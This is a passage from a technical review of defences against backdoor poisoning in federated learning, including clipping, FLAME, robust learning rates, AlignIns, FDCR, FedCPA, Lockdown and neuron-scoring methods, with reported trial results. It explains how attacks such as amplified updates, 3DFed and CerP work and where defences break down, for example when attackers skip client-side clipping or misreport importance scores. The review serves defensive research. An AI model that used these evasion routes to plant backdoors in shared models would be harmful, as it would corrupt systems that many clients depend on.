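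More than half of that gain came from one dataset, where accuracy rose from 55.43% to 62.78%. On ECG5000, a set of heartbeat recordings, clipping lowered accuracy from 92.38% to 87.99%. Yuan and colleagues suspect that clipping removed honest contributions. That is plausible, but a simpler clipping defence scored 92.01% on the same recordings, so the drop may be due to this particular bound or its combination with the other steps. These figures are accuracies under attack and don't measure how often a trigger succeeded.

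*Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents ABBR, a framework with a stricter clipping rule. ABBR shortens every accepted update above the median length to the shortest length in the round. With lengths of 1, 4, 5, 6 and 9, the update of length 5 is unchanged, while the one of length 6 shrinks to 1. The rule is meant to give an undetected attacker less influence than most honest clients have. However, it also shortens an honest update just above the median to the minimum, and it leaves an attacker's update just below the median unchanged. A single client can also lower the minimum used for clipping.

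In peer-to-peer federated learning, which has no central server, each participant combines its neighbours' updates with its own. Syros, Yar and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning*, had each participant clip its neighbours' updates to one bound and its own to another. They report that this prevented the backdoors they tested without reducing accuracy. A central server cannot use this defence directly because it has no update of its own to trust.

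A server can also give each layer its own bound, so that a large change in one layer doesn't shrink the rest. In the two-coordinate example, suppose the useful 6 and the backdoor's 8 are in different layers, each with a bound of 3.54, which keeps the total length at 5. Both become 3.54, so the useful part is as large as the backdoor instead of three quarters of its size. But if the useful part were 8 and the backdoor 6, both would still become 3.54, and the useful part would no longer be larger. Per-layer clipping shrinks updates most in the layers that change most, which helps only if the backdoor is in those layers. It cannot separate a backdoor from useful learning within the same layer.

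### FLAME

Short malicious updates, such as those of the 3DFed attack described earlier, fall below any reasonable bound, so clipping doesn't change them. FLAME therefore puts clipping between two other steps.

First, the server measures the angle between every pair of clients' models. It then uses the HDBSCAN clustering algorithm to look for a dense group that contains more than half of the clients, and discards the models outside it. Amplification doesn't affect this step because it changes an update's length but not its direction.

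Next, the server clips the accepted updates to $S_t$, the median length of all updates in the round, including the discarded ones, and averages them. Finally, it adds random noise to every parameter of the new model, with standard deviation

$$\sigma = \lambda S_t$$

where $\lambda$ is 0.001 for images and text and 0.01 for network traffic.

With those settings, the total noise is longer than any clipped update. The CIFAR-10 model has about 2.7 million parameters, so the noise has a length of about $0.001 \times \sqrt{2{,}700{,}000}\; S_t$, or $1.6 S_t$, while a clipped update is at most $S_t$ long. The model can tolerate this because the noise is random, so very little of it points in any particular direction. Nguyen and colleagues present a proof that enough noise removes backdoors, but part of the proof covers only linear models, and they rely on experiments for deep networks.

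One of those experiments separates the three steps. In the network-traffic task, 40 of 100 clients were malicious, and the team measured the model at several noise levels:

| Noise $\sigma$ | Measure | Noise only | Filtering and noise | Filtering, clipping and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Attack success | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.01 | Main-task accuracy | 100% | 80.5% | 100% |
| 0.08 | Attack success | 3.5% | 0% | 0% |
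| 0.08 | Main-task accuracy | 66.7% | 66.7% | 100% |
| 0.10 | Attack success | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.10 | Main-task accuracy | 54.2% | 66.1% | 87.6% |

In this experiment, noise alone removed the backdoor only when there was enough of it to ruin the model. With filtering, a small amount of noise was enough. Adding clipping as well raised accuracy at every noise level, possibly because a few very long honest updates had been distorting the average. The task is easy, though, and a model trained without attackers reaches 100% accuracy on it.

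FLAME also did well overall in its original tests. Against a constrained attack, it reduced the backdoor's success rate to 0% on Reddit text, CIFAR-10 and network traffic, and kept main-task accuracy within 0.4 points of its level in training without attackers. It reduced the success rates of two other attacks on CIFAR-10 to 4.0% and 0.5%, but main-task accuracy was 5.0 and 3.7 points lower than without a defence.

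### Honest clients that FLAME excludes

Exclusion is harsher on honest clients than clipping. Clipping halves an update that is twice as long as the bound, but a client outside the accepted group contributes nothing in that round. FLAME excludes clients based on the direction of their updates, so clients with unusual data are the most likely to be left out, even if their updates are short.

The size requirement probably explains why FLAME discarded five of the 16 honest clients in the test by Wan and colleagues. FLAME must accept a group of at least $n/2 + 1$ clients, which is 11 in a round of 20. If it accepts exactly 11 honest clients, it discards the other five along with the four attackers. The match with the five discarded in the test is strong evidence for this explanation but not proof, because HDBSCAN may also choose a larger group, and in one of the original tests it accepted everyone.

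Whenever FLAME accepts only a bare majority, its false-positive rate rises as attackers become rarer. With $f$ attackers, all of them discarded, the rate is

$$\frac{n/2 - 1 - f}{n - f}$$

In a round of 20 clients, this is 31% with four attackers, 42% with one and 45% with none. A server that faces few attacks would therefore lose the most work from honest clients.

The original paper's results show signs of the same problem, but its terminology makes them hard to see. Its "true-positive rate" is the share of discarded clients that were malicious, which this report calls precision. On Reddit text, FLAME discarded every malicious client, but its precision was 22.2%, so it also discarded about 3.5 honest clients for each malicious one.

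The required group size is adjustable. *DOPA* runs FLAME with a minimum of $n - f$ clients, where $f$ is the largest number of attackers the server expects. With 20 clients and $f = 4$, the server can discard at most four. This limit protects honest clients, but the server has to guess $f$, and it must accept some attackers if there are more than $f$ or if it discards an honest client instead of an attacker.

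In another of the original tests, each of 80 attackers among 200 clients poisoned a different proportion of its data, so that their updates ranged continuously from nearly honest to clearly malicious. The filter caught none of them, and only a third of the clients it accepted were honest. It must therefore have discarded about 80 of the 120 honest clients, raising the attackers' share from 40% to 67%. The backdoor's success rate was 100% with filtering alone. Adding clipping and noise reduced it to 0%, with main-task accuracy at 100%.

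Rejecting so many honest clients lowers average accuracy only slightly. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under FLAME fell from 91.9% to 91.0% as the data became completely non-IID. On network traffic without attackers, FLAME needed an average of 1.67 extra rounds to reach 99% of normal accuracy. The remaining clients apparently held enough similar data. These averages would not show a loss confined to a few clients whose data nobody else had and whom the filter repeatedly rejected.

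### Differential privacy and secure aggregation

Some systems have to clip whether or not it stops backdoors, because they promise differential privacy. This is a mathematical guarantee that the published model would be almost as likely if any one client's data were missing. For a training procedure $M$, two sets of clients $D_1$ and $D_2$ that differ by one client, and any set of possible models $R$,

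$$\Pr[M(D_1) \in R] \leq e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D_2) \in R] + \delta$$

Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean stronger privacy. The server provides this privacy by adding enough noise to hide any one client's effect. Without clipping, that effect has no limit, so no fixed amount of noise would be enough. With a bound $C$ and $m$ clients, adding or removing one update changes the sum by at most $C$, or the average by at most $C/m$ if the server always divides by $m$.

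*On the Convergence of Differentially Private Federated Learning on Non-Lipschitz Objectives* (2021) explains that a higher clipping bound biases the average less but requires more noise for privacy. Neither effect depends on the length of a malicious update, so the best bound for privacy is not necessarily the best one against backdoors.

Defences against backdoors often use the methods of differential privacy without providing its privacy guarantee. FLAME's noise corresponds to $\varepsilon = 3{,}705$ for images, which is far too large to protect anyone's privacy. The 2020 study that repeated the digit experiment also tested much stronger privacy, with clients adding the noise themselves, but the three Reddit backdoors still succeeded 43–55% of the time at $\varepsilon = 1.7$. Privacy noise is therefore no substitute for a backdoor defence. Syros and colleagues wrote in 2023 that most federated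 deployments used neither differential privacy nor secure computation.

Under secure aggregation, the server cannot see individual updates, so each client has to clip its own. This is enough for privacy, because an honest client's privacy depends on the length of its own update, but it does not protect against backdoors, since an attacker can skip the clipping. Sun and colleagues suggest cryptographic proofs that an update is within the clipping bound, but in 2019 making such proofs efficient was still an open problem.

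Defences that compare clients' updates need more than a proof of each update's length. Nguyen and colleagues built a private version of FLAME that splits every update into two secret shares and gives one to each of two servers, which calculate the result together. The updates stay private as long as the servers don't collude. One round with 100 clients and a model of about 20 million parameters took roughly six hours.

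Zhang and colleagues found that FLAME took about four hours with 32 clients and a ResNet-18, and that the servers exchanged about 17,000 gigabytes in that time. ABBR reduced this to just over two minutes and less than four gigabytes by calculating the distances after a random projection to 2,332 dimensions. The projection can hide small differences between clients, so ABBR relies on its strict clipping rule to limit the damage from attackers that the filter misses.

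Whole-update filters have less overhead when run in private, because computing distances requires mainly additions and multiplications. The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean have to compare secret numbers one coordinate at a time, and secure comparisons have more overhead. Defences that compare individual weights between clients also need these comparisons, for each of the eleven million weights in a ResNet-18.

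## Trials of defences that act on single weights

A server can examine each coordinate of the clients' updates separately instead of clipping whole updates. It can compare how far the updates move a weight, check whether they move it in the same direction, or compare how much the weight matters to the clients' models. Some defences use this information to edit individual coordinates, and others use it to score clients.

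### The median and the trimmed mean

The oldest of these defences replace the average with a statistic that extreme values barely affect. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analysed the two such statistics introduced earlier, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean.

Suppose eight honest clients change a weight by −4, −3, −2, −1, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which average to zero, and two attackers send the same positive value. The trimmed mean removes the two lowest and two highest values.

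| Attackers' value | Average | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 1.5 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.17 |

Both rules protect well against the value of 50, but against the value of 5 they let the attackers move the weight further than plain averaging does.

Yin and colleagues proved that the trimmed mean's error is of order $\alpha/\sqrt{N} + 1/\sqrt{nN}$, where $\alpha$ is the share of malicious clients and $N$ is the number of examples per client. The first term shrinks as clients get more data, because honest updates then become more alike. The result requires all honest clients to draw their data from the same distribution. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) points out that it also requires a limit on how skewed honest gradients are in any coordinate. Without that limit, the error grows with $\sqrt{d}$, as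 described earlier.

In *Towards Attack-tolerant Federated Learning via Critical Parameter Analysis* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2023), the trimmed mean and the median had mixed results against backdoors. Four of the 20 clients were malicious, and half of the clients took part in each round. On non-IID CIFAR-10, attack success was 71.0% with plain averaging, 51.4% with the trimmed mean and 77.8% with the median. The median also lowered main-task accuracy from 72.1% to 65.6%. When the attackers poisoned a larger share of their data, the trimmed mean reduced attack success from 50.9% to 19.0%, but the median raised it to 70.6%. On TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, attack success stayed above 96% with either rule.

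Han and colleagues say the median does poorly on non-IID data because under-represented updates have little effect on it. If only three of ten clients have pictures of ships, the median change to a weight that helps recognise ships will come from the other seven.

### Voting on the direction of each weight

Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel (2020), in *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate*, treat the sign of each client's change as a vote to move a weight up or down. The server adds the votes, counting +1 for up and −1 for down, and compares the result with a threshold $\theta$:

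$$\eta_j = \begin{cases} \eta & \text{if } \left|\sum_k \mathrm{sgn}(\Delta_{k,j})\right| \geq \theta \\ -\eta & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The server then multiplies the average change to weight $j$ by $\eta_j$. If too few clients agree on the direction of the change, $\eta_j$ is negative and the server moves the weight in the opposite direction to the average. Ozdayi and colleagues reason that honest clients and attackers want to move at least some weights in different directions, so votes on those weights will be divided.

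With ten clients and a threshold of 4, the server follows the average only if at least seven clients vote the same way. The table shows three possible weights, with $\eta = 1$.

| Weight | Clients' changes | Sum of votes | Average | Server's step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful to nearly everyone | Nine +1, one −1 | 8 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Carries a backdoor | Two attackers +8, four honest +1, four honest −1 | 2 | +1.6 | −1.6 |
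| Helps recognise lorries | Four with lorry pictures +10, six without −1 | −2 | +3.4 | −3.4 |

No attacker tampered with the lorry weight, but the server still moves it in the wrong direction. Non-IID data produce many such disagreements among honest clients.

Honest clients may also have no consistent preference about a backdoor weight. If eight of them vote at random and two attackers vote up, the server reverses the step about 60% of the time. Since that is more than half the time, the attackers' contribution is pushed backwards on average. But the server reverses the step about 66% of the time if all ten clients vote at random, as they might on a weight with no role in the attack, so the rule can weaken a backdoor without singling out its weights.

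The votes also don't reflect the size of each change. If eight honest clients move a weight by −1 and two attackers move it by +10, enough clients agree for the server to follow the average of +1.2. Clipping limits such large values, and Ozdayi and colleagues note that the server can combine the two methods.

Their own trials used small networks, with about a tenth of the clients malicious. On Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothes) with IID data, the rule reduced attack success from 100% to 0%, while accuracy fell from 93.4% to 92.9%. The coordinate-wise median left attack success at 100%. On handwritten digits divided by writer, the rule reduced attack success from 99.5% to 0%, and accuracy fell from 98.5% to 95.2%.

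The rule can also remove a backdoor that is already in the model. On Fashion-MNIST, Ozdayi and colleagues switched the rule on at round 41, when attack success was 100%, and by round 124 it had fallen to 0%. On the digits, a threshold of 7 cut attack success from 99% to 2%, but it had risen to 45% by round 500. With a threshold of 8, attack success ended at 1.4%.

Defending against more attackers requires a higher threshold, which reverses more of the honest clients' learning. When 16 of 40 clients were malicious, Ozdayi and colleagues required 30 to agree. Attack success was still 0%, but accuracy fell from 92.7% to 82.5%, even though the honest clients had IID data.

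Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025) found a much larger loss of accuracy in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection*. On non-IID CIFAR-10, the rule kept attack success between 0.2% and 3.3%, but it reduced accuracy from 85.1% to 59.9% in training without attackers. On non-IID CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 35.8%, and one attack still succeeded 98.9% of the time.

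*Parameter Disparities Dissection for Backdoor Defense in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) reports that the rule had almost no effect. With three attackers among ten clients, attack success on CIFAR-10 was 58.8% with or without it, and accuracy barely changed. The threshold was probably too low to reverse many steps.

### Using signs to reject clients

AlignIns, the defence that Xu and colleagues propose, also takes a vote on the sign of every weight, but uses the result to judge clients. For each weight, the server records the majority direction:

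$$p_j = \mathrm{sgn}\left(\sum_i \mathrm{sgn}(\Delta_{i,j})\right)$$

It then looks at the $k$ largest coordinates of each client's update, where $k$ is normally 30% of all the parameters, and calculates the share that match the majority:

$$\rho_i = \frac{\text{number of the } k \text{ largest coordinates with } \mathrm{sgn}(\Delta_{i,j}) = p_j}{k}$$

If an update has ten coordinates and two of its three largest match the majority in sign, $\rho_i$ is 2/3. Xu and colleagues leave out the smaller coordinates because, in a large network, millions of unimportant signs could hide a difference in the important ones.

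The server also calculates the cosine similarity between each update and the current shared model. It rejects a client if either score is more than one standard deviation above or below the median, so a client can also be rejected for being too similar to the majority. Finally, it clips the accepted updates to their median length and averages them.

In the main non-IID trial on CIFAR-10, four of 20 clients were malicious. With AlignIns, attack success was between 1.1% and 2.7% under three kinds of attack, compared with 42–86% under plain averaging. A filter that removed exactly the malicious clients left attack success at 1.8%. In training without attackers, AlignIns lowered accuracy from 85.1% to 83.8%.

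Xu and colleagues also tested the steps separately. The table shows attack success on CIFAR-10 under one of the attacks.

| Steps used | IID data | Non-IID data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6% | 86.3% |
| Sign comparison | 2.9% | 94.1% |
| Cosine with the shared model | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Both | 2.0% | 47.0% |
| Both, followed by clipping | 2.4% | 1.7% |

When the clients had similar data, comparing signs was enough. On non-IID data, comparing signs alone did no better than plain averaging, and whole-update clipping made the largest difference. Xu and colleagues say that clipping makes malicious updates easier to detect. But the server clips only after filtering, so clipping can help detection only in later rounds, by changing the model that clients start from.

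The evidence for concentrating on the largest coordinates is also mixed. With both scores but no clipping, attack success was 47.0% when the server used the top 30% of coordinates, 77.9% with the top 50% and 61.8% with the top 70%. The lack of a steady trend suggests that results vary a lot by chance between runs.

The limit of one standard deviation is strict enough that it would reject just over half of honest clients if the two scores were independent and normally distributed. Loosening both limits to two standard deviations raised attack success from 1.7% to 57.5%. Tightening only the cosine limit to half a standard deviation raised the success of another attack from 2.3% to 63.6%, possibly because it rejected too many honest clients.

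AlignIns provably keeps its result within a bounded distance of the honest average if fewer than about a third of clients are malicious. Like the guarantees discussed earlier, this bound doesn't rule out a backdoor, and AlignIns later failed in another group's test.

### Fisher information

Signs and sizes show how a client changed a weight, but not how much the model's predictions depend on it. Fisher information measures this dependence. For weight $j$, the usual estimate is

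$$F_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,y)} \left(\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x, w)}{\partial w_j}\right)^2$$

Here $p(y \mid x, w)$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label $y$ of input $x$. The derivative is the rate at which the logarithm of this probability changes as the weight changes. Squaring it prevents opposite effects from cancelling out. If the derivative is +2 on one picture and −2 on another, the average is 0 but $F_j$ is 4, so the weight matters much more than one with derivatives of +0.1 and −0.1, for which $F_j$ is 0.01.

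The full Fisher matrix also records how every pair of weights acts together. For 11 million weights it would have about 120 trillion entries, so most methods keep only one number per weight. *Fisher-Informed Parameterwise Aggregation for Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Data* (2026) criticises this shortcut for ignoring how weights interact. For example, if a prediction depends only on the sum of two weights, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the prediction unchanged, although each weight looks important separately.

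Huang and colleagues use Fisher information in a defence called FDCR. Each client calculates $F_j$ for every weight on its own data, rescales the values to between 0 and 1, and sends these importance scores $I_{k,j}$ to the server with its model. The server divides each update by the learning rate to get $g_{k,j}$ and multiplies it by the scores:

$$\tilde{g}_{k,j} = I_{k,j}\, g_{k,j}$$

It then measures how far each client's weighted update is from the weighted average $\tilde{g}$ of all clients:

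$$V_k = \frac{1}{d}\sum_j \left(\tilde{g}_j - \tilde{g}_{k,j}\right)^2$$

A clustering algorithm groups clients by $V_k$, and the server rejects the group with the larger average. The rule has no exception for rounds in which the groups are similar, so the server would probably reject some honest clients even when there are no attackers.

Finally, the server rescales the accepted updates by multiplying each change by

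$$\frac{2}{1 + e^{-I_{k,j}}}$$

This factor is 1 for the least important weights and 1.46 for the most important. It is meant to speed up useful learning, but if the server accepts an attacker by mistake, it also enlarges changes to the weights that matter most for the backdoor.

Huang and colleagues tested the steps with three attackers among ten clients. The table shows attack success on non-IID data, calculated as 100% minus the "backdoor failure rate" they report.

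| Steps used | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8% | 99.7% |
| Rejecting clients | 10.4% | 38.1% |
| Rescaling weights | 57.4% | 99.6% |
| Both | 9.5% | 11.7% |

Most of the defence's effect came from rejecting clients, and rescaling alone had almost no effect. Combining the two did much better than rejection alone on Fashion-MNIST, but these are single runs with a fixed random seed, so it is unclear whether rescaling caused the improvement.

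The importance scores did seem to help with rejection. Without them, attack success on CIFAR-10 was 71.0% instead of 10.4%. But DnC, an older defence that looks for outlying updates without using importance scores, limited attack success to 9.8% in the same setting, though its accuracy was 5.6 points lower than FDCR's. In a test on USPS handwritten digits with more strongly skewed data, attack success was 22.2% under FDCR and 12.4% under Multi-Krum, which compares whole updates by distance.

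In one of the Fashion-MNIST tests, the attack success rate under a defence based on a trimmed median was 0% because the model had stopped working. Its main-task accuracy was 10%, which is what guessing among ten classes would give.

FDCR's main weakness is that clients calculate their own importance scores, so it relies on malicious clients to report theirs honestly. Huang and colleagues criticise other defences for similarly relying on malicious clients to follow instructions. They also acknowledge that FDCR doesn't remove a backdoor already in the shared model.

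### The most and least important weights

FedCPA, the defence by Han and colleagues, uses a simpler measure of importance that the server can calculate itself:

$$p_{i,j} = |\Delta_{i,j} \cdot w_{i,j}|$$

A weight scores highly if it is large and has changed a lot. Han and colleagues found that honest clients tend to have similar sets of most important and least important weights, even on non-IID data, and that training on poisoned data disturbs both sets.

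For each client, the server lists the top 1% and bottom 1% of weights, about 110,000 each in ResNet-18. To compare two clients, it measures the overlap of their top lists (the number of shared weights divided by the number in at least one list) and how closely the clients rank the shared weights. It does the same for their bottom lists, then adds the four numbers to get the clients' similarity. A client's score is its average similarity to the clients in the round plus its similarity to an earlier shared model. Including the shared model helps when, by chance, most clients in a round are malicious.

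The server rescales these scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, and converts a rescaled score $s$ into a weight in the average:

$$\lambda = \ln\frac{s}{1-s} + 0.5, \quad \text{limited to the range 0 to 1}$$

Clients with scores below about 0.38 contribute nothing, and those with scores above about 0.62 count in full. Because the lowest score is always 0, the server excludes at least one client in every round, even in rounds without attackers.

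In the CIFAR-10 trial with the same four attackers among 20 clients, FedCPA reduced attack success from 71.0% to 21.9% and accuracy from 72.1% to 68.8%. When the attackers poisoned 80% of their data instead of half, attack success fell from 50.9% to 12.5%. The difference was larger on TinyImageNet, where attack success under FedCPA was 43.2% with half of the attackers' data poisoned and 4.8% with 80% poisoned. Heavier poisoning probably makes malicious clients easier to recognise.

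The results also depended heavily on the length of the lists:

| Share of weights in each list | Attack success | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 63.4% | 61.0% |
| 1% | 12.5% | 72.3% |
| 2% | 15.6% | 67.7% |
| 5% | 51.6% | 60.2% |

At 0.5% and 5%, the defence was no better than plain averaging, under which the attack succeeded 50.9% of the time. The drop in accuracy would have been the only warning for a server that did not know the trigger.

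The least important weights were more informative than the most important ones. Removing the bottom lists raised attack success from 12.5% to 36.8%, while removing the top lists raised it to 18.9%. Han and colleagues take this as support for their idea that poisoning uses weights that ordinary training leaves idle. Another possible reason is that all clients start from the same model, so weights close to zero are near the bottom of every client's list unless that client changes them. The bottom lists may partly measure how much a client has changed these weights, whether or not they carry the backdoor.

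### Restricting which weights can change

Another approach is to limit the weights that a client or the server may change. Huang, Hu and colleagues designed *Lockdown* (2023) after finding that ordinary pruning works poorly in federated learning because of what they call poison-coupling, in which the backdoor and ordinary learning end up in the same parameters. Lockdown tries to keep them apart during training. Each client searches for a subset of weights that suits its data and trains only those. The server combines the updates and later deletes weights that too few clients have selected. If $m_{k,j}$ is 1 when client $k$ has selected weight $j$ and 0 otherwise, the server keeps the weight only if

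$$\sum_k m_{k,j} \geq q$$

where $q$ is the quorum. With ten clients and a quorum of five, the server deletes a weight that only two attackers selected. It also deletes a weight that only three honest clients with lorry pictures selected.

Lockdown did fairly well in the 20-client tests by Xu and colleagues. On non-IID CIFAR-10, attack success ranged from 1.2% to 8.0%, and accuracy without attackers was only one point lower than under plain averaging. On non-IID CIFAR-100, however, attack success reached 40.1%. When only 20 of 100 clients trained in each round, attack success exceeded 99.9% on both IID and non-IID CIFAR-10. Each client then trained in about a fifth of the rounds, which may have been too few for honest and malicious clients to settle on different weights.

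Lockdown also depends on malicious clients searching for weights as instructed. If an attacker instead trains the backdoor into weights that honest clients have selected, this could bring back the coupling that Lockdown is meant to prevent, and the quorum would then keep those weights.

*SparseFed* (Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021) restricts the server's step instead. Clients' updates are clipped and combined, and the server applies only the $k$ largest coordinates of the result. Suppose ten clients train two weights, and the server will change only one weight. All ten clients move the first weight by 1, so its average change is 1. One of them, an attacker, also moves the second weight by 5 while the others leave it alone, so its average change is 0.5. The server therefore changes only the first weight. But it would also ignore the second weight if the change of 5 came from an honest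 client with unusual data.

Keeping only the largest coordinates can favour a concentrated backdoor. In the earlier example, an attacker shifted 11,000 of 11 million weights by three standard deviations, or $3s$. If four attackers among 20 clients shift the same weights, the average shift is $0.6s$, while averaging reduces the random noise to about $0.22s$. A server that applied only the largest 1% of coordinates would keep just over half of the backdoor's weights but less than 1% of the others. Clipping would hardly change the attackers' updates because they are only 0.45% longer than honest ones. In real training, honest clients also agree on many large changes, which could push the backdoor's weights out of the top 1%.

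### What the defences assume

| Defence | Use of the information | What the server must see | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, trimmed mean | Editing | Individual updates | An honest majority with similar data |
| Robust learning rate | Editing | The sign of every client's changes and their average | Few attackers; honest clients agree on useful weights |
| AlignIns | Scoring | Individual updates | Fewer than about a third of clients are malicious |
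| FDCR | Scoring, then rescaling | Individual updates and importance scores | Clients report their scores honestly |
| FedCPA | Scoring | Individual updates | Honest clients share their most and least important weights |
| Lockdown | Editing | Which weights each client selected | Clients follow the training procedure |
| SparseFed | Editing | The combined update, if clients clip their own | Useful changes are larger than malicious ones after averaging |

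SparseFed is the easiest of these defences to combine with secure aggregation because the server needs only the sum of the updates to choose the largest coordinates. Under secure aggregation, however, attackers could skip the clipping.

The scoring defences depend less directly than the editing ones on clients having similar data, because they can still work when honest clients' updates differ at many weights, as long as attackers' updates differ more or in a different way. The non-IID results for AlignIns without clipping show that this condition can also fail.

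### Whether these defences find the backdoor's weights

The trials of AlignIns, FDCR and FedCPA show that malicious clients can differ from honest clients in their patterns of signs or important weights, but they do not show which weights carry the backdoor.

Ozdayi and colleagues came closest to testing which weights carry the backdoor. After each round, they used Fisher information and triggered images to find the 100 weights that mattered most for the attacker's label and the 100 that mattered most for the correct label. They then tracked whether the server's updates to these weights favoured the attackers or the honest clients. On balance, the updates favoured the honest clients under the robust learning rate, where the backdoor failed, but soon favoured the attackers under plain averaging.

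This suggests that the rule affects weights relevant to the backdoor. But these are only 100 of the network's roughly 1.2 million weights, and Ozdayi and colleagues describe the balance as only "loosely correlated" with how well the model learned the backdoor. The test also doesn't compare how often the rule reversed these weights with how often it reversed others. The accuracy lost on non-IID CIFAR-10 suggests that it reversed many useful weights as well.

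Lockdown comes closer to identifying suspect weights because it deletes a specific set. But its abstract describes these as "malicious/dummy parameters", a term that also includes weights that do nothing. If attack success falls after the server deletes the whole set, the backdoor may have depended on only a few of them.

A researcher could test this as in the layer-swapping experiments, by restoring the flagged weights to clean values and comparing the result with that of restoring the same number of randomly chosen weights from the same layers.

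## Trials of defences that score neurons and layers

ResNet-18 has about eleven million weights but only about 4,800 filters and 18 layers. A defence that scores each filter or layer has far fewer things to test than one that scores each weight, and it can add up changes too small to notice in individual weights. These advantages depend on the backdoor being concentrated in a few filters or layers, and editing a whole filter or layer also changes weights that don't carry the backdoor.

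### What grouping gains and loses

In the earlier example, a malicious client shifts 11,000 of 11 million weights by three standard deviations. Flagging every weight beyond three standard deviations has a false alarm rate of 0.27%, which produces about 29,700 false alarms. The same rate produces about 13 false alarms among 4,800 filters, and usually none among 18 layers.

Grouping also makes the attack easier to see if the shifted weights are concentrated in a few filters, but not if they are spread evenly over the network. The largest filters have 4,608 weights each, so 11,000 shifted weights could fill two of them and part of a third. The change to each filled filter would be more than three times its normal length, while the length of an honest filter's change varies by chance by only about 1%. If the attacker spreads the shifted weights evenly, each large filter contains about five of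 them and its change is 0.45% longer than normal, which is less than the random variation.

Grouping also makes edits less precise. If a filter contains 50 shifted weights, a server that deletes the filter also removes its other 4,558 weights. This matters less if a defence only scores clients.

### A neuron's score from its weights

A server that doesn't know the trigger can't measure how strongly each neuron reacts to it. *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) proposed a substitute measure that needs neither the trigger nor any images.

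The substitute is the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function $f$ can magnify the difference between two inputs. It is the smallest $L$ for which

$$\lVert f(x) - f(x') \rVert \leq L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

for every pair of inputs. The function $f(x) = 3x$, for example, has $L = 3$.

Adding a trigger $g$ to a picture $x$ changes the input by $\lVert x - (x \oplus g) \rVert$. The first layer magnifies this difference by at most its own constant $L_1$, the second by at most $L_2$, and so on. The ReLU step between layers never magnifies a difference. Wan and colleagues apply this reasoning layer by layer to bound the average change in the output of neuron $k$ in layer $l$, which they call its backdoor energy:

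$$\mathrm{BE}_{l,k} \leq L_{l,k} \left(\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} L_i\right) \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - (x \oplus g) \rVert$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pictures. Within one layer of one model, only the constant $L_{l,k}$ differs between neurons, so it is enough to rank them, and it depends only on the weights. In a fully connected layer, it is the Euclidean norm of the neuron's weights, so a neuron with weights 3 and 4 scores 5. For a filter, Zheng and colleagues arrange the weights in a matrix with one row for each input channel and approximate the constant by the matrix's largest singular value.

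The score is an upper limit on a neuron's response, which may be much smaller. Suppose a trigger changes a neuron's two inputs by 0.8 and −0.6. If the neuron's weights are 3 and 4, its output doesn't change, because $3 \times 0.8 - 4 \times 0.6 = 0$. A neuron with weights 0 and 2 has a lower score, 2, but its output changes by 1.2. So the theorem can't show that high scores mark the neurons that carry a backdoor.

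Zheng and colleagues tested this by comparing the scores with neurons' actual responses to the trigger in a backdoored ResNet-18, and found a strong correlation. Most of the neurons that reacted unusually strongly to the trigger also had unusually high scores. They then deleted every filter whose score was more than three standard deviations above its layer's average. Over seven attacks on CIFAR-10, average attack success fell from 98.7% to 2.8%, while accuracy fell only from 94.0% to 93.4%. Fine-Pruning left attack success at 39.3%, even with 500 clean images.

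These were finished models, trained in one place. The best cut-off also varied, from three to four standard deviations for most networks to about nine for VGG-16.

### Pruning by the score and sorting clients by it

Wan and colleagues used the same score in two ways in federated learning, so their results directly compare editing models with only scoring them. In FedCLP, the server prunes every client's model by Zheng's rule and then averages the pruned models. In MARS, the server uses the scores only to decide which clients to reject. The table gives their results on non-IID CIFAR-10 with four attackers among 20 clients. The CerP attack adjusts the trigger while keeping the malicious model close to those of honest clients.

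| Attack | Measure | Plain averaging | FedCLP | MARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplified updates | Attack success | 99.7% | 10.9% | 9.4% |
| Amplified updates | Main-task accuracy | 78.3% | 75.0% | 85.2% |
| CerP | Attack success | 93.7% | 11.0% | 10.0% |
| CerP | Main-task accuracy | 84.5% | 78.5% | 85.4% |
| 3DFed | Attack success | 96.8% | 7.6% | 9.9% |
| 3DFed | Main-task accuracy | 84.4% | 69.3% | 85.1% |

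A clean model has a success rate near 10% in these tests, so both methods stopped 3DFed, but pruning lowered accuracy by 15 points. FedCLP prunes every model in every round, including those of honest clients, whereas Zheng and colleagues had pruned one model once. Some of the filters FedCLP deletes are evidently useful. The loss was smaller on CIFAR-100, where accuracy under the same attack was only 1.2 points lower than with plain averaging. A better cut-off might have reduced the loss on CIFAR-10.

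MARS avoids this loss because it works without identifying which high-scoring neurons are malicious. It joins each client's top 5% of scores from every layer into one list and compares the lists by Wasserstein distance, which ignores the order of the entries. For two lists of equal length, this distance is the average difference between paired entries after both lists are sorted.

Wan and colleagues illustrate this with three short lists of scores. Backdoored model A has 1, 2, 3, 4, 5; backdoored model B has 5, 5, 3, 2, 2; and honest model C has 1, 1, 1, 1, 1. Sorting B's scores gives 2, 2, 3, 5, 5, which differ from A's by 1, 0, 0, 1 and 0, an average of 0.4.

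| Distance | A and B (both backdoored) | A and C | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 6.16 | 5.48 | 6.16 |
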